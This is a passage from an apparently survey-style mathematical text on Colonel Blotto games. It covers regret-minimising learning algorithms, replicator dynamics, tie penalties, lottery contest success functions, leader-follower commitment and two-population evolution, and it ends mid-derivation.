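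The averages do well because multiplicative weights limits regret, which is the payoff of the best single strategy in hindsight minus what the player earned. Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) quote the standard bound in *Sampling Equilibria*. With N strategies, payoffs between −L and L, and a suitable step size, regret after T rounds is at most a constant times L√(T ln N), so regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

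Suppose each player's average regret is at most δ. Then each player's best reply to the opponent's average strategy earns at most δ more per round than that player actually earned. Their actual earnings sum to 0, so the two best replies together earn at most 2δ, and each average strategy is within 2δ of optimal. This holds even if the strategies played each round never converge.

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, going from 28 allocations to 235 million increases the number of rounds needed only about sixfold, if payoffs stay in the same range. The difficulty in the larger game is storing a weight for each allocation.

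### Learning as a way to compute strategies

Beaglehole and colleagues found a way to use the weights without storing them. An allocation's past losses are the sum of its losses on the separate battlefields, so its weight is a product with one factor for each battlefield. Let ℓₖ(y) be the total loss so far from sending y soldiers to battlefield k, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, set the step size. An allocation's weight is β raised to the power of its total loss. The method then works as follows:

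1. After each round, update ℓₖ(y) for every battlefield and every possible number of soldiers. With 120 soldiers and six battlefields, this table has 726 entries.
2. Let Fₖ(s) be the total weight of all the ways to divide s soldiers among the first k battlefields. Calculate it one battlefield at a time from Fₖ(s) = Σ β^(ℓₖ(y)) Fₖ₋₁(s − y), where y runs from 0 to s.
3. Draw the number of soldiers for the last battlefield, n, with probability proportional to β^(ℓₙ(y)) Fₙ₋₁(S − y), where S is the budget. Repeat with the soldiers that remain and the previous battlefield, until every battlefield has its soldiers.

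This method draws each allocation with exactly the right probability. If two simulated players use it for long enough, their average strategies are close to optimal.

Valles and Beaglehole (2024) implemented the method in *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting*. With 20 battlefields and 30 soldiers per side, their implementation took 17.6 seconds to bring the two players' combined average regret below 0.05. An earlier program took 9 minutes and 13 seconds but gave an exact answer. A game with 10 battlefields and 2,500 soldiers per side took 6 hours and 16 minutes. Giving extra weight to the latest round speeds up learning when players use whole mixed strategies, but it didn't help with sampled allocations.

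They also applied the algorithm to visits by US presidential campaigns in 2008 and 2020. In their model, each undecided voter chooses a side with probability equal to that side's share of the visits to the voter's state, and the campaigns maximise expected electoral votes. In 2008, the Republicans made 114 visits to nine battleground states and the Democrats made 98. Given the Republicans' actual visits, the algorithm concentrated the Democrats' visits on four states, including three of the four most valuable, and put almost none in the rest. In 2020, when the Democrats had 45 visits and the Republicans 61, it concentrated the Democrats' visits on five of eight states.

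These results don't show that the campaigns made a mistake. The algorithm learned by playing repeatedly against the rival's actual visits, which no campaign can do. It also maximised expected electoral votes instead of the probability of winning the election.

In November 2026, Bichler and Ghosh combined multiplicative weights with a similar step-by-step calculation, but for divisible budgets. Their algorithm uses a finite set of candidate allocations but checks the result against every possible reply in the continuous game, which avoids the problem with grids. The table compares running times, leaving out constant and most logarithmic factors. S is the larger budget in whole soldiers, n is the number of battlefields, and ε is the permitted error. The running times for whole soldiers are for a fixed maximum payoff.

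| Method | Soldiers | Answer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm from 2019 | Whole | Exact | S¹³n¹⁴ |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, general case | Whole | Within ε | n⁴(log S)⁴/ε⁶ |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, S at most of order n² | Whole | Within ε | Sn²/ε² |
| Bichler and Ghosh, any budgets | Divisible | Within ε | n + min(n, 1/ε)²/ε⁵ |
| Bichler and Ghosh, balanced games | Divisible | Exact | n |

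Doubling the number of soldiers multiplies the first running time by 8,192 but only doubles the third. For a fixed error, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of battlefields. Higher accuracy can still take much more computation, since halving the error can multiply the second term by up to 128.

The exact method for balanced games combines the General Lotto marginals into allocations that always meet the budget, without using learning. It applies when no battlefield's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger. An earlier method was only approximate, and its running time grew with the square of the number of battlefields.

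## Which changes to the payoffs make optimal play stable?

Changing the payoffs instead of the learning rule can also lead a population to optimal play under the replicator equation. Only some changes work, and making the game more realistic isn't enough.

In classic Blotto, winning a battlefield by one soldier earns the same payoff as winning it by six, and the result on one battlefield doesn't affect the value of another. General Blotto, which Golman and Page introduced in 2009, relaxes both rules. *Private Blotto* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) describes it as allowing smooth payoffs on single battlefields and on combinations of them. Golman and Page found that most of these games still have no pure equilibrium. But in a learning model based on the replicator dynamics, General Blotto may be more predictable than the original, so adding realistic structure can make the game less complex.

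A predictable population is not necessarily at an optimum, though. The cycle through (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) repeats exactly, so an observer could forecast it indefinitely, but it never reaches the optimum.

### Paying for the margin of victory

The six-soldier game shows what a smoother payoff can do. (The examples here are not Golman and Page's.) Suppose a side that wins a battlefield by d soldiers gains dᵃ there and the other side loses dᵃ. With a = 0, this is the classic game. Other exponents give three different outcomes:

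- If a is between 0 and 1, each of the seven types loses to at least one other. Even (4,2,0), which never loses on average in the classic game, now loses narrowly to (3,3,0). The optimum must therefore be a mixture.
- If a is exactly 1, a player's total is the number of soldiers they sent minus the number the rival sent. That is always 0, so every game is a draw and selection changes nothing.
- If a is above 1, (6,0,0) beats every other type, and its share grows until everyone plays it.

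The last result holds because both sides have six soldiers. Suppose the rival sends y and z soldiers to the two battlefields that (6,0,0) leaves empty. The rival then has y + z fewer soldiers than (6,0,0) on the third battlefield, so (6,0,0) gains (y + z)ᵃ there and loses yᵃ + zᵃ on the other two. When a is above 1, the gain is larger than the loss unless y or z is zero. Each of the other six types sends soldiers to both of those battlefields in at least some orders.

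### Why many changes leave the cycle in place

All these versions are still zero-sum, so a population cannot converge on a mixed optimum, whatever the battlefields are worth. This is because the population's relative entropy from the optimum stays constant when the only types present are those the optimum uses.

The same is true if a player earns a bonus for holding two particular battlefields, as long as the other side loses the same amount. A constant-sum change can make optimal play attract nearby populations only if the optimum is a single type that beats every other type, as (6,0,0) does when a is above 1.

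Charging players for using a particular type doesn't help either. Suppose only the three types in the cycle are present and (3,3,0) costs its users 0.1 per game. The rest point moves, but in an odd way:

| | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with no charge | 14.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Share if (3,3,0) costs 0.1 | 18.6% | 42.9% | 38.6% |

The charged type, (3,3,0), keeps its share because (2,2,2), which it beats, becomes common enough to compensate it. The population still circles around the new rest point, because the shares change as they would in a constant-sum game. Giving 0.1 to everyone who meets a (3,3,0) player would make the game constant-sum again, and it would not affect how the shares change, since every type would gain the same amount.

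### Making ties costly

A change that does work is to charge both sides c for each tied battlefield. A stalemate might wear down two armies without giving either any ground, for example. When two players of (2,2,2) meet, they tie on all three battlefields and each pays 3c. Two players of (3,3,0), each using a random order, tie on 5/3 battlefields on average, and so do two players of (4,1,1). Players of different types in the cycle never tie on any battlefield, because their allocations have no amounts in common. Only the payoffs on the diagonal change:

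| | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2) | −3c | −1 | 1 |
| (3,3,0) | 1 | −5c/3 | −1/3 |
| (4,1,1) | −1 | 1/3 | −5c/3 |

At c = 0.1, the rest point moves to shares of about 0.145 for (2,2,2), 0.440 for (3,3,0) and 0.416 for (4,1,1). Write r, p and s for the current shares, and r*, p* and s* for the shares at the rest point. The relative entropy D from the rest point now changes at the rate

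D' = −c[3(r − r*)² + (5/3)(p − p*)² + (5/3)(s − s*)²].

This is negative everywhere except at the rest point, so a population that starts with all three types spirals into the rest point, however uneven their starting shares. As a type spreads, its members meet and tie with each other more often. These ties lower their payoffs, which slows the type's growth.

Near the rest point, a lap still takes about 16.6 units of time but now reduces the distance to the rest point by about 63%. With c = 0.01, a lap reduces it by only about 9%, so a small cost is enough for convergence, but the population may need many laps.

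The general principle comes from the stable games of Hofbauer and Sandholm. Take two groups, one playing x and the other y. The game is strictly stable if, for any two different mixtures,

U(x, x) + U(y, y) < U(x, y) + U(y, x).

The inequality means that players do worse on average within their own groups than across groups. In a constant-sum game its two sides are equal, so classic Blotto has no pull towards the optimum. With costly ties, the inequality means that players tie more often within their own groups than across them. If a strictly stable game has an equilibrium that uses every type, the replicator equation converges to that equilibrium from any starting point with all types present.

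A bonus for ties has the opposite effect. If each side receives 0.1 for a tied battlefield, the shares follow the same paths as when each side loses 0.1, but backwards in time and with (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) swapped. The rest point is at about 0.145, 0.416 and 0.440, and a small deviation from it grows about 2.7-fold on each lap. The population spirals outwards and spends longer and longer stretches with almost everyone playing a single type.

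Once the bonus exceeds 0.2, evolution can stop at (3,3,0). Players in a population that all play (3,3,0) then earn more than 1/3 per game from ties, while a newcomer who plays (4,1,1), the best reply in the classic game, wins only 1/3.

### What happens with all seven types

The three-type example leaves out (4,2,0), and this omission matters once ties lower payoffs. At the rest point for c = 0.1, the three types each earn −0.067, but (4,2,0) would earn −0.043 because it ties less often. So (4,2,0) would spread, and the rest point is not an equilibrium of the full game.

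To find the equilibria of the full game, it helps to look at marginals. If two strategies send v soldiers to a given battlefield with probabilities μ(v) and ν(v), they tie on an average of

3 Σ μ(v)ν(v)

battlefields. Now suppose the population's marginals are uniform over the numbers from 0 to 4. Sending v ≤ 4 soldiers to a battlefield earns (2v − 4)/5 − c/5. Over three battlefields and six soldiers, this adds up to −3c/5 for every type with no amount above 4. The type (5,1,0) earns −1/5 − 2c/5, which is lower as long as c is below 1, and (6,0,0) earns less still. Any mixture with uniform marginals is therefore an equilibrium, and for costs between 0 and 1 there are no others.

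Selection also leads there. The relative entropy from any of these equilibria falls at a rate of at least

3c Σ (μ(v) − μ*(v))²,

where μ is the population's current marginal and μ* is the uniform one. If all seven types are present at the start, the marginals converge to uniform, and (5,1,0) and (6,0,0) die out.

Penalizing ties considerably narrows down the optimal strategies of the classic game. Without the penalty, a population that always plays (4,2,0) is in equilibrium, but its members tie with each other on an average of one battlefield per game. A newcomer who plays (3,3,0) ties with them on an average of only a third of a battlefield, so (3,3,0) spreads when ties are penalized.

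But the cost can't distinguish between mixtures with the same marginals, because they tie equally often and earn the same payoffs. The equilibria lie on a line between two mixtures:

| Mixture | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) | (4,2,0) | (3,2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end of the line | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Other end | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Reached from equal shares of all seven types | 5% | 25% | 25% | 35% | 10% |

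The starting shares determine where on the line the population settles. Let q be the share of (4,2,0) and w the share of (3,2,1). The ratio qw²/(rps) never changes, because its numerator and denominator grow at the same rate. If all seven types start with equal shares, the ratio is 1, so the population settles at the last row, the only point on the line with that ratio. The final shares are the same for any c between 0 and 1, but the population converges more slowly when c is lower.

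*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, which covers even numbers of battlefields, also finds that strategies with uniform marginals are the ones that remain equilibrium strategies when the value of a tie changes slightly. In the six-soldier game, they also remain equilibrium strategies whether a tie carries a small penalty or a small bonus. But selection moves the population toward them only when ties carry a penalty, and with a bonus it drives the marginals away from uniform.

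In the game with 120 soldiers and six battlefields, the same calculation gives uniform marginals from 0 to 40. Two players then tie on an average of 6/41 battlefields, or about 0.15, so the penalty for ties has a much weaker effect.

### When battlefields depend on each other

Proving that a game has an equilibrium, even a unique one, doesn't show that a population will reach it. In the three-type game with a tie bonus of 0.1, selection drives the population away from the only equilibrium. Most work on linked battlefields is about equilibrium, so stability needs a separate argument.

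Stephenson (2024), in *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields*, studies players who divide a fixed budget among several prizes. Each prize is split in proportion to a power of what the players invest in it. If the prizes are complements, so that a large share of one is a poor substitute for a small share of another, there is a unique pure equilibrium, even when a tiny advantage in investment captures almost an entire prize. If each player's payoff is instead the sum of their shares, every equilibrium is mixed when the split is sensitive enough to investment.

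The harmonic mean is one payoff of this kind. With three prizes, it is 3 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the player's shares, and it is 0 if any share is 0. If each prize is split in proportion to the soldiers sent, then against (2,2,2), another (2,2,2) earns 0.5, (3,2,1) earns 0.45 and (4,1,1) earns 0.4. The type (3,3,0), which beats (2,2,2) in the classic game, earns nothing because it gets no share of the third prize.

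If each prize is instead split in proportion to the soldiers raised to some power γ, a player who sends x₁, x₂ and x₃ against (2,2,2) earns

3/[3 + (2/x₁)^γ + (2/x₂)^γ + (2/x₃)^γ].

For any positive γ, the even split is the only allocation that maximises this. It is therefore the unique best reply to itself and an ESS, so a population that already plays mostly (2,2,2) will return to it. The even split is stable because it does strictly better than every alternative when nearly everyone else uses it, not because players do worse against their own kind. This argument doesn't cover populations that start far from the even split.

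Battlefields can also be linked by spillovers, as when people in one constituency see advertising aimed at a neighbouring one. In *Interconnected Conflict*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2024) study a model in which effort on one battlefield also counts, to some degree, on others. Players have no fixed budget, but all the effort they use reduces their payoff. Greater effort improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists and, except in special cases, is unique.

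Suppose there are three battlefields worth 1 each, effort costs both players 1 per unit, and a player's probability of winning a battlefield is their share of the total effort there. If effort on one battlefield has no effect on the others, each player puts 0.25 into every battlefield in equilibrium. Now suppose 20% of any effort on the first battlefield also counts on the second, and 60% on the third. Each player then puts 0.625 into the first battlefield, 0.125 into the second and nothing into the third, which they contest only through the spillover from the first.

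Each player still spends 0.75 in total and wins each battlefield half the time. Spillovers change where players spend, but not how much they spend in total or how often they win, a result Dziubiński and colleagues call network invariance. It depends on the odds staying the same when both sides multiply their effort by the same factor. If each side has some chance of winning without any effort, stronger spillovers can raise total spending. These results describe equilibrium, and the paper doesn't model a population moving towards it.

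In Donahue and Kleinberg's Private Blotto games, each soldier chooses a battlefield independently instead of being sent there by a colonel. An arrangement is stable if no soldier wants to move alone. This makes it a pure equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that soldiers will return to it after a disturbance. Suppose there are more soldiers than battlefields, all the battlefields are equally important, and each soldier holds one of two opposing views. If the majority decides each battlefield, a stable arrangement exists for all but finitely many combinations of group sizes, but it may spread the soldiers very unevenly. If the outcome on each battlefield is the average view of the soldiers there, any stable arrangement spreads them almost evenly.

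### Battlefields that contain games

*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) drops the rule that the larger force wins and puts a second game on each battlefield instead. Players first divide their soldiers without seeing the other side's allocation, then choose actions in every battlefield's game. In each of these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the payoffs depend on the soldiers sent there. For example, a political party might divide its money among states and let each state branch decide how to spend its share.

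Afiouni and colleagues prove that if soldiers are indivisible and players add up their payoffs across battlefields, an equilibrium exists and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. But the whole game is still constant-sum, so if it is symmetric and the optimal strategy is mixed, a single population under the replicator equation can't converge to that strategy from nearby, however elaborate the battlefield games are.

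If a player's score is the expected payoff on their worst battlefield, a game with indivisible soldiers may have no equilibrium when both sides allocate soldiers, though it has one when only one side does. The standard replicator model also does not cover this score, because the payoff against a mixed population is not the average of the payoffs against its members.

When soldiers are divisible, the paper considers only equilibria in which players choose a fixed allocation and randomise within the battlefield games. When both sides allocate soldiers, such an equilibrium may not exist even if payoffs change smoothly with the number of soldiers. Equilibria with random allocations may still exist, but the paper leaves them for future work.

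Afiouni and colleagues also computed equilibria for games with indivisible soldiers and added payoffs. In their test games, a side's probability of winning a battlefield was its share of the soldiers there, and either side could double the stakes. With 35 battlefields and budgets of 125 and 70, a regret-based learning method got close to equilibrium in 121 seconds, while linear programming took about 4,800. With 50 battlefields and budgets of 200 and 100, learning took about 9,500 seconds, and linear programming had not produced an answer after 26,000. As in ordinary Blotto, this kind of learning converges in the players' average strategies.

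## What if the larger force does not always win?

In the classic game, one extra soldier wins a battlefield for certain. In a market or an election, outspending a rival usually just improves the odds. A contest success function is a formula for those odds. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, require only that the two sides' probabilities add up to 1 and that sending more never lowers a side's probability of winning. The most common choice gives a side that sends x soldiers against y a winning probability of

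xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ),

or 1/2 if both send nothing. The number r measures how decisive a larger force is. If r is 1, the battlefield is a lottery in which each soldier is a ticket, and 3 soldiers beat 2 with probability 60%. With r = 2 the probability is 69%, and with r = 10 it is 98%. As r grows, the formula approaches the classic rule.

The case r = 1 comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which is spending to capture wealth instead of creating it. Paarporn and Marden consider it a good model of market competition and cybersecurity investment, where each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before.

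Payoffs below are the expected number or total value of battlefields won. With three equal battlefields and equal budgets, 1.5 is therefore a draw.

### Allocating in proportion to value

Suppose each player has a budget of X and values battlefield i at vᵢ, and the values add up to V. The proportional allocation assigns Xvᵢ/V to battlefield i, which is an even split when all battlefields have equal value.

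Against y soldiers, the probability of winning rises with x at the rate

r·xʳ⁻¹·yʳ/(xʳ + yʳ)².

If r is at most 1, this rate falls as x increases, because xʳ⁻¹ doesn't rise and the denominator does. Each extra soldier on a battlefield then adds less than the last, so the payoff is strictly concave. (For r = 1, the second derivative is −2y/(x + y)³, which is negative.)

At x = y, an extra soldier raises the chance of winning a battlefield at the rate r/(4y). If both players allocate in proportion to value, each gains rV/(4X) from an extra soldier on any battlefield. Moving a soldier between battlefields therefore brings no first-order gain, and diminishing returns make the move a loss. Against the proportional allocation, every other allocation, and every mixture that includes one, earns less than V/2. The proportional allocation is therefore the only best reply to itself, which makes it an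 evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), meaning that a population using it can drive out any rare alternative.

The game is still constant-sum, so the proportional allocation also earns more than V/2 against every other allocation. With r = 1, (2,2,2) wins 1.57 battlefields on average against (3,2,1), 1.67 against (4,1,1) and 1.8 against (3,3,0). In the classic game, (3,3,0) beat (2,2,2) and kept the cycle going, but here it loses.

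The proportional allocation can therefore invade any population as well as defend itself. Under the replicator equation, its share grows as long as anyone uses a different allocation. With the won-minus-lost score used earlier for the six-soldier game, if 1% of a population plays (2,2,2) and the rest play (3,2,1), the share of (2,2,2) reaches 99% after about 69 units of time.

Evolution can reach the proportional allocation even if no one uses it at the start, provided that new allocations sometimes appear. Suppose everyone uses some other allocation, y. Against y, a newcomer earns V/2 by also using y and more by using the proportional allocation. Because payoffs are concave, the newcomer also earns more than V/2 at every point on the straight line between the two. A newcomer who moves part of the way can therefore take over, and then another can move further.

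### How decisive can battlefields be?

Concavity fails when r is above 1, because the first few soldiers sent against a large force then achieve almost nothing. But the proportional allocation remains an ESS for values of r somewhat above 1.

To see why, we can measure x in units of the opponent's force, so that y is 1, and draw the tangent to the winning probability at x = 1. Its height is 1/2 + (r/4)(x − 1). For r up to 2, the winning probability never rises above this line. With r = 2, for example, this means x²/(x² + 1) ≤ x/2, which is the same as (x − 1)² ≥ 0. Adding up these bounds across battlefields, weighted by value, gives at most V/2, and only the proportional allocation reaches that total within the budget. With equal budgets, the proportional allocation is therefore an ESS for every r up to 2, whatever the number of battlefields and their values.

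When r is above 2, the line drops below zero at x = 0, so the bound fails for an empty battlefield. This suggests attacking the even split by abandoning one battlefield and dividing the soldiers among the rest. With three battlefields, (3,3,0) wins each of the first two against (2,2,2) with probability 1.5ʳ/(1.5ʳ + 1). It earns more than 1.5 if this probability is above 3/4, which requires 1.5ʳ > 3, or r above about 2.71. No other allocation beats the even split at a lower r.

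| r | (3,2,1) against (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) against (2,2,2) | Probability that (3,3,0) wins a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 48% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 78% |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.97 | 97% |
| Classic rule | 1.50 | 2.00 | 100% |

With more battlefields, abandoning one frees fewer soldiers for each of the others but also gives up a smaller share of the total value. The second effect is stronger, so the threshold falls towards 2. It is about 2.41 with four equal battlefields, 2.29 with five and 2.12 with ten. With two battlefields, abandoning one never helps, because the other is worth only half of the total.

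The last column of the table is for players who want to win most of the battlefields. To get a majority against (2,2,2), (3,3,0) must win both battlefields it contests. Its chance of doing so exceeds 1/2 when 1.5ʳ is above 1 + √2, which means r above about 2.17. With three equal battlefields and equal budgets, maximizing the chance of a majority differs from maximizing the average number of wins, unlike under the classic rule, because a player can now win all three. At r = 2.5, (3,3,0) wins only 1.47 battlefields on average against (2,2,2), but it wins a majority 54% of the time.

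### Small and large mutations

The second column of the table never rises above 1.5. Moving one soldier away from the even split loses at every finite r, but moving two can win.

With divisible soldiers, the second derivative of the winning probability at x = y is −r/(4y²), which is negative for every r, so a sufficiently small change from the even split always loses to it. How small the change must be depends on r. At r = 10, (2.1, 2.1, 1.8) loses narrowly to (2, 2, 2), earning 1.498, but (2.2, 2.2, 1.6) earns 1.54. For large r, moving soldiers from one battlefield equally to the other two beats the even split once each of those two gains about 12/r² of a soldier.

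Small mutations also lead a population towards the even split, whatever r is. When everyone sends y soldiers to a battlefield, an extra soldier there adds r/(4y) to the chance of winning it, which is largest where y is smallest. A newcomer who moves a small number of soldiers from a battlefield with more to one with fewer therefore does better than everyone else. When the battlefields have unequal values, the same argument leads to the proportional allocation.

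Suppose r = 4, soldiers can't be divided, and each member always uses its amounts in the same order. In a population playing (3,3,0), a newcomer playing (3,2,1) earns 1.66 and takes over. A newcomer playing (2,2,2) then earns 1.61 against (3,2,1) and takes over. If mutations move only one soldier at a time, the population stays at (2,2,2), because (3,2,1) earns just 1.39 against it. But if a mutation occasionally moves two soldiers, (3,3,0) can appear directly, earn 1.67 and take over, and the cycle repeats.

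A population can therefore spend a long time at an allocation that withstands all its neighbours and then lose it to a distant one. An ESS must withstand both neighbouring and distant allocations, and (2,2,2) doesn't when r is above 2.71. No other strategy is an ESS in that range either. A mixture can't be one, as in the classic game, and small changes defeat every allocation except the even split. So when every allocation is available and the population changes only by imitation, it is in the same situation as in the classic game.

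### When is there a pure equilibrium?

For r = 1, Lawrence Friedman solved the two-player game in 1958 as a model of advertising. In the only equilibrium, both players allocate their budgets in proportion to the battlefields' values, even if the budgets differ. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) extends the result to any number of players. Each player's expected share of the total value equals their share of all the players' resources. With budgets of 6 and 3 and battlefields worth 3, 2 and 1, the players send (3, 2, 1) and (1.5, 1, 0.5), and the richer one expects 4 of the 6 points.

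More generally, *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* proves that two players have a pure equilibrium for any budgets and prizes if r is at most 1 on every battlefield. It also constructs examples that have no pure equilibrium even though r exceeds 1 on only one battlefield. These results are consistent with the thresholds above, which are for equal budgets. Suppose there are two equal battlefields, r is 2, and the budgets are 5 and 2. If the stronger side splits evenly, the weaker side wins 0.28 of a battlefield by splitting evenly and 0.39 by sending both soldiers to one. But if the weaker side always chooses the same battlefield, the stronger side can concentrate there and leave a token force on the other, which the weaker side should then attack, so no pair of fixed allocations is an equilibrium.

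The players may also disagree about what the battlefields are worth. Osório (2013), in *The lottery Blotto game*, computes all the pure equilibria of a lottery version for any values the players assign. *A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations* (2018) proves that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players and characterises all the equilibria when there are two. There can be more than one equilibrium, and the equilibrium allocations needn't be proportional to either player's values.

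In *Networks in Conflict*, Xu, Zenou and Zhou (2019) let different players fight on different battlefields and make effort costly. Under mild conditions on the costs and the odds of winning, pure equilibria exist and form a convex set, so any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium is unique if the cost function is strongly monotone, which roughly means that marginal costs rise fast enough. A fixed budget with no other costs doesn't meet this condition.

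When players want a majority of the total value and r is 1, a battlefield's importance depends on how often it is pivotal, meaning that winning it turns a losing set of battlefields into a winning one. A battlefield's Banzhaf index is its share of all pivotal cases. Mark Lake proved in 1979 that players with equal budgets allocate in proportion to this index, provided that no set of battlefields is worth exactly half of the total.

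With battlefields worth 2, 1, 1 and 1, the large one is pivotal in six winning sets and each small one in two, so the large one gets 6/12, or 50%, of the budget. With values of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the large one gets 7/11, or 64%. The equilibria of these two games under the classic rule give the large battlefield similar shares (50% and 58%), but they use hundreds of allocation types instead of one fixed allocation.

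For unequal budgets, Duffy and Matros prove that there can be at most one pure equilibrium, in which both players divide their budgets in the same proportions. With three battlefields, one exists if neither budget is more than three times the other; with four, their general guarantee covers only ratios between 9/11 and 11/9. With five, the proportions can depend on the budgets. If the budgets are 2 to 1 in the last example, the large battlefield's share in any pure equilibrium is 8/13, or 62%, instead of 64%. (An experiment, *Stochastic Asymmetric Blotto Games* (2017), compares behaviour under the two objectives.)

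### Committing first

In the classic six-soldier game, a player who reveals an allocation always loses by one battlefield. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) studies the lottery version, where one player, the leader, commits to an allocation and the follower sees it before choosing. It shows that revealing an allocation in this version can be harmless or even useful.

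The follower's best reply sends each soldier where it adds most to the follower's payoff. If that reply covers every battlefield, the two players' combined force on each battlefield is proportional to √(vy), where y is the leader's force there and v is the battlefield's value to the follower. Suppose the leader commits to (4,1,1), the battlefields have equal value and the follower also has six soldiers. The square roots of the leader's forces are 2, 1 and 1, so the combined forces are 6, 3 and 3, and the best reply is exactly (2,2,2). Against (3,2,1), the best reply is about (2.01, 2.09, 1.89).

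If the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's is the same on every battlefield, the leader commits to its equilibrium allocation from the simultaneous game and gets the same payoff as in that game. Otherwise, the two games have the same outcome only if that ratio takes exactly two values across the battlefields and the players' budgets are in one particular ratio.

In one of the paper's examples, the leader values two battlefields at 1 and 5, while the follower, whose budget is 1, values them at 1 and 0.5.

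| Leader's budget | Order of play | Leader's allocation | Follower's allocation | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simultaneous | (0.025, 0.475) | (0.340, 0.660) | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| 0.5 | Leader first | (0.136, 0.364) | (0.559, 0.441) | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | (0.667, 1.333) | (0.833, 0.167) | 4.889 | 0.611 |
| 2 | Leader first | (0.543, 1.457) | (0.847, 0.153) | 4.915 | 0.657 |

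When the leader has the smaller budget, it puts more into the first battlefield as a diversion. The follower values that battlefield, so it moves resources there, leaving fewer for the one the leader wants. When the leader has the larger budget, it instead concedes some of the first battlefield. Both players gain, which is possible because they value the battlefields differently and the game is no longer constant-sum.

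Committing first can't help the leader much if it already has most of the combined budget. In simultaneous play, a leader with a given share of the combined budget gets at least that share of the total value it places on the battlefields. With equal budgets, it already gets at least half, so committing first can at most double its payoff. If the leader's budget is relatively very small, committing first can multiply its payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

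### Smooth odds without a stable allocation

Smooth odds alone do not guarantee that a fixed allocation is stable. Some contest success functions depend only on the difference between the two forces. One is the logit form, e^(Rx)/(e^(Rx) + e^(Ry)), which Vu and colleagues list as a classic contest success function alongside the power form used so far. The logit form is smooth and also approaches the classic rule as R grows.

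With the logit form, an extra soldier on an evenly contested battlefield adds R/4 to the probability of winning, however many soldiers are already there, so there is no added incentive to reinforce neglected battlefields. If R is 1, (2.5, 2.5, 1) earns 1.514 against (2, 2, 2), whereas in the lottery it earns 1.444. Much smaller shifts of the same kind also raise the payoff, because two small advantages add slightly more than one disadvantage of twice the size takes away. The same kind of shift works against any fixed allocation, so with equal budgets and three or more equal battlefields there is no pure equilibrium, and no ESS, for any R.

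This matters for a model designed to avoid mixed strategies. Ferdowsi, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Colonel Blotto Game*, give a player who sends x against y a fraction

1/2 + arctan(k(x − y))/π

of the battlefield's value. They argue that fixed allocations are easier to compute and use than random ones, and that partial payoffs can account for resources destroyed in a lost battle. For unequal budgets and large enough k, they derive a family of what they describe as pure equilibria. The weaker side chooses any allocation, and the stronger side adds a particular surplus on each battlefield.

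The derivation finds the stronger side's best reply but not the weaker side's. Suppose the battlefields are worth 2, 1 and 1, the budgets are 13 and 6, and k is 1. If the weaker side plays (2,2,2), the formula gives (5,4,4) as the stronger side's reply, and the weaker side earns 0.5 of the 4 points. But against (5,4,4), the weaker side could earn 1.66 by sending all six soldiers to the large battlefield. The result therefore applies when the weaker side commits first and the stronger side replies, not when both choose at once.

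### Many battlefields and nearly decisive odds

When r is large, the even split no longer works, and exact mixed equilibria are hard to find. Vu and colleagues offer an approximation that is simple to use when there are many battlefields. They call it the independently uniform strategy:

1. Draw an amount for each battlefield independently, from the optimal marginals of the General Lotto game (uniform between 0 and twice the fair share if budgets and values are equal).
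2. Multiply all the amounts by the same number so that they add up to the budget. If the budget is 6 and the draws are 1, 3 and 4, the player sends 0.75, 2.25 and 3.

The second step can change the amounts a lot with three battlefields, but it changes them very little with hundreds, because the draws then almost always add up to nearly the right total. Under the classic rule, Vu and colleagues prove that if both players use such strategies, neither can gain more than a fraction ε of the total value by switching. With n battlefields, ε shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many battlefields. The result also covers unequal budgets and players who value the battlefields differently, as long as the values stay within fixed bounds.

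The same strategies are approximate equilibria under other contest success functions, with an additional error that depends on how far the odds differ from the classic rule. For the power form, this error vanishes as r grows, but at a fixed low r it remains however many battlefields there are. With r = 1, equal budgets and many equal battlefields, an opponent who splits their budget evenly wins about 55% of the battlefields against the independently uniform strategy.

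## What if the players have unequal budgets, unequal values or several rivals?

So far, a single population has supplied both players. This works only if the players are in identical positions, because a player with two soldiers can't copy an allocation that uses three. If the players differ, each needs its own population. Members copy successful members of their own population but play only against members of the other.

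### Two populations

Let xᵢ be the share of Blotto's population that uses allocation i, and yⱼ the share of the enemy's population that uses allocation j. The replicator equations are

xᵢ' = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)
yⱼ' = yⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ).

They look the same as before, but the payoff fᵢ now depends only on the enemy's shares, and gⱼ only on Blotto's.

Take the small game with two battlefields in which Blotto has three soldiers and the enemy has two. Suppose Blotto's population uses only (2,1) and (1,2), and the enemy's uses only (2,0) and (0,2). If x is the share of (2,1) and y is the share of (2,0), then

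x' = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)
y' = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x),

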